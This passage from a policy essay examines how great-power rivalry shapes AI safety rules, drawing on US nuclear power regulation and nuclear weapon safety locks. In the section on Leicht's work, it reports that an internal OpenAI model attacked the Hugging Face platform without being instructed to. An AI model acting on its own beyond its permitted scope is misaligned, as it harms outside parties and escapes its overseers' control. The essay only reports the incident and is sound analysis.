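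The political examples are perhaps more convincing than the economics. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but Congress did not enact it. Supporters had warned that the country would lose the race to China without it. OpenAI told the federal government that state rules might weaken national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Abiri chose these examples to illustrate a thesis, so they don't show how often the China argument helps the case for safety rules instead. Still, they show that people who want fewer rules find the argument at least as useful as safety advocates do.

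Abiri finds a narrower version of the same pattern in China. In 2023, the Chinese government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, along with an unrealistic demand that output be accurate. It kept strict content controls, security assessments and a duty to register algorithms. This roughly fits the formula in the previous section, because controls that the Communist Party valued for its own reasons survived the pressure to move faster, while requirements with less support did not.

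Safety advocates could respond that their opponents will invoke China regardless, so they may as well argue in the same terms. That seems reasonable, but it leaves them with few arguments for a safety test that clearly slows America down.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have used the supposed arms race with China to take over the setting of *risk thresholds*, the levels of danger above which someone has to act. They say these thresholds should be a matter for democratic debate. Looser thresholds can be hard to notice, because a test can stay in place while the level of danger that counts as a pass rises.

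Their main comparison is with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, and a design target of one in 100 million. If all 340 million Americans were exposed, the limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target three or four. Starr thought engineers should calculate such risks and society should decide which ones to accept. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. Even a 10% risk is 1,000 times Starr's upper limit, although the numbers aren't directly comparable because his limit measures deaths per year.

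Khlaaf and Myers West also complain that AI companies use the terms of safety engineering without its rigor. A *safety case*, for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one particular use. Some developers now use the term for broad claims about whether a model could cause a catastrophe, without setting a numerical threshold or specifying a use. In the Defense Department, a unit devoted to rapid experimentation replaced a task force that was supposed to work out how to evaluate AI models for military use.

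This criticism is persuasive about vague standards, but the history makes rivalry's role less clear. Khlaaf and Myers West emphasize that Starr developed these ideas during the nuclear arms race. Rivalry with the Soviet Union evidently didn't prevent engineers from proposing strict limits. Who sets the threshold may matter more than how intense the competition is.

### Secrecy, and the difficulty of going back

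In 2025, Leicht accepted that AI might one day need military-style control but objected to treating this as inevitable. He saw little sign of it at the time. President Trump, for example, talked mostly about civilian benefits and risks when he announced Stargate, a plan for 500 billion dollars of private investment in computing for OpenAI. Leicht suspected that predictions of a security takeover were helping to cause one. AI companies could use security requirements to keep out new competitors, defence contractors could win business, and safety advocates could gain Republican allies. Everyone else would then adjust their proposals to fit the expected trend, which would strengthen it. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that *Situational Awareness* makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

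Leicht's main worry about safety was secrecy. Once the facts about a model are classified, officials can tell outside experts that they don't know enough to object, and can withhold decisions from the public. He also thought the change would be practically irreversible, because companies would depend on defence contracts and the Pentagon would defend its new budget. If Leicht is right, security arguments could produce durable institutions while preventing outsiders from checking whether they still reduce harm.

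By August 2026, Leicht had concluded that security control would come regardless. In *Locked Down*, he describes how an internal OpenAI model attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. The government had stopped Anthropic from widening access to one of its security programmes, asked OpenAI to delay a release, and used export controls to force an Anthropic model off the market temporarily. Executive Order 14409 had given the NSA a central role in deciding which models count as a security concern.

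Leicht now wants to share this control more widely. He argues that civilian agencies should stay involved, because they are easier for elected politicians to oversee than intelligence agencies are. He also wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, since laws written in a panic tend to give the president more power. He favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, which provides for outside evaluators. If these evaluators become better than the NSA at testing AI, intelligence agencies can't claim that only they understand the risks. Leicht also wants protection for whistleblowers and a body that investigates AI accidents.

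He admits that none of this would stop a determined government. But his account suggests that rivalry was not officials' only motive, and perhaps not their main one. He says the Treasury Secretary became involved because small banks were worried about hacking. Visible accidents and a frightened industry at home can apparently persuade a government that dislikes regulation to act, even without rivalry.

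### Threats to the nation and threats to humanity

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined how American institutions talk about these dangers. They labelled passages in their 25 texts with 30 codes, such as "adversary", "regulation" and "militarization". They started with codes drawn from theory and added others as they read. They then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

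Institutions differed widely. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for about 20 percent of codes and militarization for under 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, regulation accounted for about 3 percent and militarization for 11 percent, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Scientific organizations mostly wrote about dangers to all of humanity, although Aschenbrenner was an exception.

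Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's job shapes how it describes AI. If so, the choice of agency matters a great deal, because a safety rule given to a defence body would come to be about adversaries. However, the two documents also came from different presidencies, and with only 25 texts it is hard to separate the institution's effect from the president's. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence on presidents is inconclusive.

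They also draw on Nathan Alexander Sears's 2023 dissertation at the University of Toronto, which asked why states so often fail to act on threats to all of humanity. Sears's cases include the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War and the successful agreement to prohibit biological weapons. He found that the outcome depended on the great powers, which could treat a danger as a threat to everyone when they reached a consensus, but put their own power first when they were rivals. On this account, a campaign for AI safety that stresses rivalry with China undermines the agreement needed to address the largest risks.

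The theory is plausible, but it may not explain much, because consensus among great powers is so close to joint action. The history of biological weapons also offers some support to the other side, because self-interest came before cooperation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states gave up their programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated the treaty, and that the United States wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries.

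Christopher Hobson and Olaf Corry raised a different objection in *Existential Security* (2023), a response to Sears's earlier work. They warned that appeals to the survival of humanity can also extend the reach of powerful governments. Whoever is already strong will probably decide what humanity's survival requires, so replacing "the nation" with "humanity" would not by itself remove the danger of emergency powers.

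### Does a foreign threat unite the parties?

Much of the case for basing AI safety on rivalry with China assumes that Democrats and Republicans will agree about China even when they agree about little else. In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Rachel Myrick tested whether foreign threats reduce partisan division. A threat might unite politicians by giving them the same information about an enemy, or unite voters by making them feel more American and less partisan. Myrick analysed speeches in Congress, studied opinion polls and ran a survey experiment that made a threat from China more prominent. She found little support for either idea. People's responses to a threat mostly reflected existing political divisions.

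Abiri quotes two senators, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell, who both said at a 2025 hearing that America should beat China. But Cruz wanted to do so by avoiding European-style regulation, while Democrats tended to argue that well-designed safeguards would help the country lead. A politician can therefore drop a safety measure without changing position on China, which is a weakness in a safety coalition united only by rivalry with China.

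It is less clear whether mentioning China makes ordinary people more or less favourable to AI safety rules. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came close to testing this in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a survey of 2,000 Americans. They told everyone about an AI arms race with China. Some people then read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, others that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and others an appeal to common humanity. Only those who read about the risk of war clearly preferred cooperation with China to more military investment, and many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies. The experiment suggests that hearing about China doesn't automatically make the public want to race, but it can't show what difference the mention made, because every group heard about China. Its questions were also about weapons and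 cooperation, so it doesn't show whether people who favour cooperation with China would want a three-month test for American models.

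## Civilian nuclear power: from Cold War promotion to the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The United States has regulated civilian reactors since 1954, through the worst years of the Cold War, the thaw of the 1970s, the Soviet collapse and the present competition with China and Russia. The 1954 law opened the field to private companies, largely to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and created a duty to protect the public from reactor accidents. Rivalry was a much stronger argument for the reactors than for that duty. Nuclear power is therefore a good case for studying how a slow safety measure fares when countries are competing. It is weaker evidence about safety measures justified mainly by rivalry.

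### One agency with two jobs

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If cooling fails, the fuel can melt and radioactive material may escape. Much of reactor safety therefore consists of making sure coolant always reaches the fuel.

At first the government let nobody else build reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member body with a near-monopoly on the technology, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* by Walker and Wellock (2010), two historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Tension with the Soviet Union was the justification for keeping the technology secret, but by 1954 it had become a justification for letting others develop it. Forecasts showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that American prestige would suffer if Britain or, worse,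 the Soviet Union developed it first. In 1953 AEC Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that "power hungry countries will gravitate toward the U.S.S.R." if the Soviet Union won the race.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the AEC to keep making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock judge that these tasks proved incompatible within a single agency, and that the AEC damaged its credibility by putting weapons and promotion first.

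Congress mostly pushed for faster development. In 1956 Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed a bill for the AEC to build six pilot plants itself, each of a different design. Their supporters argued that the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. AEC Chairman Lewis Strauss thought private industry would do the job better. The bill failed narrowly, which left the AEC under pressure to show results from the private programme.

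Utilities hesitated because nuclear plants would cost more than coal plants and might have accidents. The AEC offered to do research for them in its laboratories and to lend them fuel without charge for seven years. It also tried not to scare them off with regulation. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said "our great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill the technology at birth. Promoters also wanted safe reactors, because one bad accident could set the industry back by years, so they wanted to prevent a disaster without regulating so heavily that investors left.

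Engineers knew too little to write general standards, so the AEC judged each application separately. It permitted construction if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely. It settled the remaining questions before allowing the plant to operate, by which time the company had already paid to build it.

### Fermi 1

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor, later named Fermi 1, on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from the centre of Toledo. It was a fast breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, and was cooled by liquid sodium. An experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted two months earlier.

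The AEC asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, for advice. In June the committee replied that it lacked the information to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It wanted more experiments first, though it did not call the reactor dangerous.

The AEC withheld the report from the public and issued a construction permit on 4 August 1956 without holding a public hearing, which the law did not yet require. The Supreme Court later called the committee's report "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's probable safety. Congress learned of the committee's doubts from Murray, the commissioner who had warned about the power race, so worrying about the Soviet Union evidently didn't make everyone careless about safety.

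Several trade unions, including the car workers' union, challenged the permit and won in the court of appeals. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The permit allowed the company only to build the reactor, and the majority held that the AEC could leave its final safety finding until the company asked to run it. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". Refusal became harder as the company spent more, which is a form of path dependence.

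The AEC did proceed cautiously once the plant was built. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1962), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted operation at up to 1 megawatt of heat, half a percent of the 200 megawatts the company planned. On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising the power, some of the fuel melted. A piece of zirconium lining, which designers had added to protect against a meltdown, had come loose and blocked about 97 percent of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, nearly 40 percent of one assembly and about 25 percent of the other melted.

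Nobody was hurt, and the company restarted the reactor in 1970 before closing it for good in 1972. The accident doesn't prove that the committee was right in 1956, since its report had not predicted that particular failure. But Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, points out that the Fermi 1 accident repeated almost every key aspect of one at a sodium-cooled reactor in California seven years earlier. An agency that concentrated on safety might have been better at spreading the warning from that earlier accident.

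Expert review of the 1956 permit came close to being "kept in name only". The committee examined the reactor, but its advice was set aside when it conflicted with the timetable. Congress then strengthened the procedure in 1957 by making the safety committee permanent, requiring its reports to be made public, and requiring a public hearing on every application to build a power reactor.

Congress passed these rules, which slowed licensing, at a time of intense rivalry, a month before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. That counts somewhat against the prediction that safety measures which cause delay weaken as rivalry grows. However, Congress was reacting to a domestic scandal, and the same law, the Price-Anderson Act, gave the industry something in return by capping liability for an accident at $560 million, most of which the government would cover.

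### The cooling hearings and the end of the AEC

During the 1960s, utilities began ordering much larger reactors cooled by ordinary water. Experts concluded that a melted core in one of these reactors might breach the containment building. The emergency cooling system, which floods the core if a main pipe breaks, therefore became the most important safeguard. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water failed to reach the simulated core.

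The AEC issued interim standards in June 1971. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, then a small Massachusetts group, attacked them at licensing hearings for individual plants. To avoid repeating the same argument at each plant's hearing, the AEC opened a national hearing in January 1972. It lasted more than a year and produced over 22,000 pages of transcript.

Some of the critics' best witnesses were the AEC's own experts, who doubted the computer models behind the standards. AEC managers had also moved research money from the safety of the water-cooled reactors then on sale to the breeder reactor they hoped to build next. This is roughly what the multitask model would predict, because Congress could see progress on a breeder more easily than progress in preventing accidents.

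The AEC's final rules, published in January 1974, lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Critics considered the rules inadequate, but the temperature limit remained in force long after the AEC was gone. Before the hearings, the AEC had partly redirected its safety research towards promotion, and public argument restored some of the safety content.

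Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974. The following January, the NRC took over regulation, and a separate research agency, later part of the Energy Department, took over promotion. One cause was distrust of the AEC, which had been criticized almost from the start for combining the two tasks, according to the NRC's *History*. The oil embargo of 1973 had also persuaded the White House that it needed one agency for energy research, and regulation didn't belong in it.

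Relations with the Soviet Union were improving at the time, and American companies were selling reactors around the world, so the fear of losing the race had faded. The timing fits the idea that slow safety measures do better when rivalry eases, but it fits the rise of the environmental movement at least as well.

### What supported safety after 1974

The NRC still had weaknesses in its early years as an independent agency. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had made sure that operators elsewhere learned from the incident. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded better training,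 clearer control rooms and better emergency plans.

The industry also began to police itself. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and grades them. Its leaders discussed the grades in front of the companies' chief executives, which embarrassed the worst performers, and the industry's insurer came to use the grades in setting premiums. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant.

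A 1975 change to the Price-Anderson Act also gave reactor owners a financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner has to contribute. The maximum was originally 5 million dollars per reactor and is now more than 150 million. With about 95 reactors, the owners together could owe roughly 15 billion dollars for one accident.

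This made utilities unusually useful defenders of the rules. Unlike a company that sells tests, a utility that shares the cost of other utilities' accidents has reason to care whether inspections find problems. Good maintenance also partly paid for itself, since a plant that rarely broke down sold more electricity. American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000.

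Licensing hearings also helped by giving residents and outside scientists a regular chance to make the regulator answer their objections, as they had done over emergency cooling.

The NRC's requirements stayed in force after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. By then they had the support of local residents, insurers, the NRC's staff and the utilities themselves. The verdict for this period is "kept", and in many respects the safety requirements grew. There were still lapses. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection, and the agency's inspector general concluded that it had done so in large part to spare the company money.

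### Whether the rules cost more than they were worth

After Three Mile Island, the NRC often required changes to half-built plants. If a company had borrowed $4 billion at 10 percent interest, a year's delay to redo the pipework would have cost it $400 million in interest, on top of the cost of the work itself. Many companies abandoned their projects, and the country burned more coal than it otherwise would have.

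Coal smoke kills people every year, even without accidents. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fossil fuels. If regulation made nuclear power much scarcer, some rules that reduced the risk of a meltdown may have caused more deaths than they prevented. This is probably the most serious objection to the NRC's record, and it doesn't depend on great-power rivalry.

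It is harder to say how much of the decline the NRC caused. According to President Trump's order on the NRC, discussed below, the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation. But utilities also had less reason to build reactors, because growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after 1973 and interest rates rose. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for about three decades.

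The two exceptions, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licences in 2012 and started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. Their cost roughly doubled to more than 30 billion dollars. Most of the delay came after the NRC issued the licences, although its rules also affected construction.

### The rivalry argument returns

Congress acted first with the ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate 88 to 2 in June 2024. The act required the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society, and the NRC rewrote its mission statement accordingly in January 2025. Rivalry was one of several reasons for the act, since supporters wanted both to produce clean electricity and to compete with Russian and Chinese reactor exports.

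In May 2025 Trump signed four executive orders that relied on rivalry much more heavily. *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025) warned that "our adversaries" were rapidly exporting and deploying advanced reactors, and called for reactors to power military bases and AI data centres. An order on the industry's supply chains (Federal Register, 2025) cited "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" and warned that 87 percent of reactors installed worldwide since 2017 used designs from two foreign countries, presumably Russia and China.

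Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), accused the NRC of protecting Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the "domestic and geopolitical costs". It aimed to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050 and gave the NRC 18 months to revise its regulations. The NRC would have to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on whether an existing one could keep operating within a year. Caps on the hourly fees it charges applicants would enforce the deadlines, so a slow review would cost the NRC money. The order also told the NRC to cut staff, although it allowed some functions, such as new reactor licensing, to grow.

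The government made its case partly on safety grounds, arguing in the order that other sources of energy also carry risks, such as pollution, and that newer designs promise to be safer. It also listed America's "leading reputation for nuclear safety" among the things to preserve. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (White House, 2025), the administration described balancing safety concerns against economic and national security benefits.

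Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that the orders would compromise the NRC's independence and virtually guarantee a serious accident or release of radiation. His prediction of an accident or release is too confident, but his worry about independence had some basis. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's Democratic commissioners. The NRC still did not promote reactors as the AEC had, but the president had now told it to weigh the country's competitive position when it judged safety.

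### How low a dose is low enough

Order 14300 also reopened the radiation standards. Regulators use the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is harmless. The usual estimate is a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, a unit of radiation dose. American rules limit a nuclear worker to 50 millisieverts (0.05 sieverts) a year.

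A second rule requires plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" beneath that limit. Suppose this rule keeps 1,000 workers at 1 millisievert each for a year. On the linear model, that exposure would eventually cause 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.05 deaths. If all 1,000 received the legal maximum of 50 millisieverts, the exposure would cause 2.5 deaths. Without the second rule, a plant could obey the limit and still expose its workers to 50 times as much risk.

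The order says that the model lacks a sound scientific basis and leads to absurd results, such as protecting people from radiation levels below those found in nature. Very small risks are hard to measure, but in 2021 the NRC had rejected three petitions to abandon the model. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported that among about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, cancer deaths rose with dose, even at fairly low exposures.

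In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule for radiation exposure but keeping the dose limits, the Associated Press reported (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). Employers would have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limit. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal would remove ambiguity without lowering standards, and that designers of small reactors could work faster if they knew exactly what the rules required. He expected little change at existing plants. By late August the NRC was preparing to go ahead, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel 2026).

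Nieh may be right about existing plants, which have decades of practice in limiting doses, but new companies lack that experience. If the NRC adopts the proposal, the dose limit will remain, but the duty that drove most dose reductions below that limit will end. How much this reduces safety depends on how demanding the new precautions are at low doses and on whether the linear model is right.

### Reactors that the NRC does not license

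The Energy Department can approve reactors under its own control without the NRC. In *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told the department to rewrite its rules and procedures within 90 days so that test reactors could be running safely within two years of an application. He also wanted it to approve at least three reactors outside its national laboratories, and aimed to have a chain reaction started in each by 4 July 2026, less than 14 months after the order.

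The order assigns each applicant a team that must include every part of the department with authority to "oppose, or approve" the application. The team's job is to help the applicant get through the process quickly, and its members report directly to the Energy Secretary. This brings back much of the AEC's double role. An official who finds a serious fault can still object, but is also under instructions to assist the project.

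NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had cut more than 750 pages from its safety and security directives for these reactors, and had shared the new versions with companies before the public could see them. The department, which promotes nuclear power, was also the first agency to stop using the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle. It appears to have given up more safety content than the NRC, with less outside scrutiny. The department says the reactors will be safe. Shorter directives can also be better, and test reactors are often small.

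### What the NRC had made final by late 2026

The NRC's 18 months ran out on 23 November 2026. The rules that it had finished by then mostly changed procedures.

| Rule | Status | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of practice | Final, November 2025 | Removes duplicate provisions and revises some procedures |
| Sunset rule | In force, January 2026 | Gives certain regulations conditional expiry dates |
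| Government test data | Final, October 2026 | Lets applicants rely on tests from government reactor programmes |
| Contested hearings | Final, October 2026 | Aims to finish most hearings in about a year |
| Safety committee | Direct final, November 2026; comments open to 17 December | Narrows what the committee reviews |
| Radiation protection | Proposed, July 2026 | Drops "as low as reasonably achievable" |
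| Main licensing overhaul | Proposed, July 2026 | Revises reactor licensing in a 553-page rulemaking |

The first of these took effect without public comment. *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (Morgan Lewis, 2025), a law firm's analysis, took that as a sign that the NRC would move quickly wherever the law allowed. The largest item was still a proposal in July. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) called it perhaps the most consequential reform in a generation.

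The NRC kept a larger role in reviewing designs the government has already tested than Order 14300 had suggested. The order called for the NRC to look only at new risks when the Energy or Defense Department had tested a design. Under the final rule, applicants must still show that they meet all the NRC's requirements and explain any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The NRC added clarifications after receiving 136 public comments. The safety review of these designs seems largely intact, provided that NRC reviewers have the time and staff to question what other departments have approved.

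The rule on contested hearings is harder to judge. Hearings will now begin once the NRC accepts an objection, instead of after its staff finish their technical review, and the simplest should take about six months. The standards for a licence stay the same, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026). Hearings had often taken years, which was a real problem. But residents may now have to argue about a reactor before they can read the staff's full findings, and the emergency cooling dispute could hardly have been settled in six months.

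In November the NRC changed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had warned about Fermi 1. Its new rule focuses the committee on "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies and other important safety issues. Nieh said this would direct the committee's expertise to where it matters most, and its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role* (2026)). The NRC's schedule, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, had listed the change more bluntly as a "rescission" of the committee's functions.

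The NRC issued this as a direct final rule, a shortened procedure for changes it considers uncontroversial (American Nuclear Society (2026), in *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*). Michael Gayed, who writes for investors, was pleased that the rule would end mandatory committee review of 85 licence renewals (Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*). No American power reactor has yet run for 60 years, and some owners want to reach 80, so a committee of outside experts could be useful in judging how well old steel and concrete will hold up.

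The committee would presumably still have reviewed Fermi 1 under the new rule, since the reactor's design was novel. Congress also left the committee in the statute, so the NRC can narrow its work but cannot abolish it. The protections Congress wrote into law in 1957 have so far been harder to remove than the radiation standard, which the NRC can change by itself.

Rivalry only partly explains these reforms. McDermott links them to data centres' surging demand for electricity, and opponents of the linear model had been campaigning for years. The near-unanimous Senate vote for the ADVANCE Act suggests that both parties wanted faster licensing, whereas the attack on the radiation standard came from one administration. The reforms also count against the prediction that safety measures usually weaken quietly, because much of the weakening outside the Energy Department has been open. The president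 argued publicly that the country was too cautious to compete.

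## Nuclear weapons: locks on warheads and the 1963 test ban

Reactor rules slowed down a technology that governments wanted partly for prestige. Nuclear weapons mattered even more to the rivalry, as the main instruments of the Cold War, yet their safety record is mixed. The United States added safety devices to its warheads slowly and incompletely during the arms race. But the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the rivals signed in 1963 in the middle of that race, ended most radioactive fallout and is still in force.

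### Always and never

A nuclear weapon has to work whenever the president orders it and at no other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because devices that help with one requirement often hurt the other. Suppose a lock stops anyone from firing a missile without a code but jams one time in a hundred. In a force of 1,000 missiles, about ten would fail in a war. A general who expects a Soviet first strike will worry about those failures, and will worry even more that the people who send the code will be killed before they can send it.

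In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called *permissive action links*, for nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) applied to all weapons sent to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces.

Kennedy worried that people on his own side might misuse nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make a "psychotic attempt" to fire one. Kennedy had stopped sending weapons to Europe until plans for locks were under way.

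The locks therefore also helped the United States compete, because they let it keep thousands of weapons close to the Soviet bloc with less risk that someone else would start a war. This reason applied less to long-range missiles at home, which American crews already controlled.

### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missile, which went on alert in American silos during the Cuban missile crisis that October. According to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials wanted a feasibility report before deciding whether to fit it with locks.

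Minuteman launch centres had a panel with eight code wheels. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a researcher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, said that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, kept the wheels set to 00000000 until 1977. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that he told Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, who had believed the locks were real and was outraged. According to Blair, the generals feared a delayed launch more than an unauthorized one.

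The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) responded by citing the launch manuals. Under the 1973 manual, crews were to leave the wheels at zeros under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. By March 1978 the checklist included that step, and crews had to wait for the code to arrive with the launch order.

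The manuals make Blair's account hard to dismiss. If a setting every crew member knew was not really a code, as the Air Force could argue, then the panel was not really a lock. The main other safeguard was a rule that two people had to be present and turn keys, although Blair says crews routinely broke it by sleeping on duty. The lock looks like a measure kept in name only. It is a slightly unusual example, because the Air Force would have defeated the purpose of Kennedy's order without breaking its terms.

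Real codes arrived because the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. Each crew would have more frequent shifts, so the command decided to let one member nap. According to its official history, which Blair quotes, it removed the code from the launch centres to prevent an unauthorized launch while one person slept. Staffing costs explain the change better than relations with the Soviet Union, which were fairly good in 1977.

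### One in a million

Accidents were a more common danger than mad officers. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a single switch probably prevented one of them from exploding. Bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in January 1968 scattered plutonium, which can cause cancer if inhaled.

In March and April 1968, the Pentagon's liaison with the weapon builders set out numerical limits. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces them.

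- In normal storage and handling, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion over a warhead's lifetime.
- In an accident such as a fire or crash, it must not exceed 1 in a million for each warhead exposed.
- If the conventional explosive around the core goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed 1 in a million.

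If 20,000 warheads all met the first limit, the chance that any of them would ever go off in normal handling would be about 1 in 50,000 (20,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000).

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories worked out in 1972 how to meet the limit for accidents. They put the firing circuit's critical parts behind a barrier with two switches, called strong links. One closes only when an operator enters the right input, and the other only when the weapon senses the motion of a real flight. Each has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing by accident, so if they fail independently, the chance of both closing is less than 1 in a million. But a very hot fire might destroy both, so the designers added a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that breaks before the strong links do.

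### What the Drell panel found

By 1990, 22 years after the Pentagon set the limits, only 52 percent of American warheads had this system, according to a review of warhead safety that the physicists Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes did for the House Armed Services Committee. Government experts had warned since 1974 that a runway fire might scatter plutonium from a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert, or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Defense Secretary took the missile off those bombers in June 1990, after the concerns became public.

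Only 25 percent of warheads had insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. Ordinary high explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs at least 1,200. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds of the energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it.

Because of that extra weight, using the safer explosive in the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile, would have meant slightly smaller explosions, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. In 1983 planners chose the ordinary explosive instead, partly because they judged that submarines kept the warheads away from most hazards. They also used a rocket fuel that could detonate and placed the warheads around the motor that contained it.

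The panel found that the weapons programme had put military performance first and favoured new weapons over repairs to old ones. Its explanation resembles the multitask model. Range and explosive power are easy to measure, but nobody can directly confirm a risk of 1 in a billion. The committees that reviewed safety also had a conflict of interest, because the service that used a weapon chaired the committee reviewing it and employed most of the members. The panel proposed that independent teams with direct access to senior officials look for faults.

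Others were less worried. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder called the nuclear safety record "perfect" because no American weapon had ever accidentally produced a nuclear explosion. That record is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the weapons met their safety limits. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. Even if each had carried a 2 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, 20,000 times the limit, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would have been about 52 percent (0.98^32).

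### Safer because there were fewer

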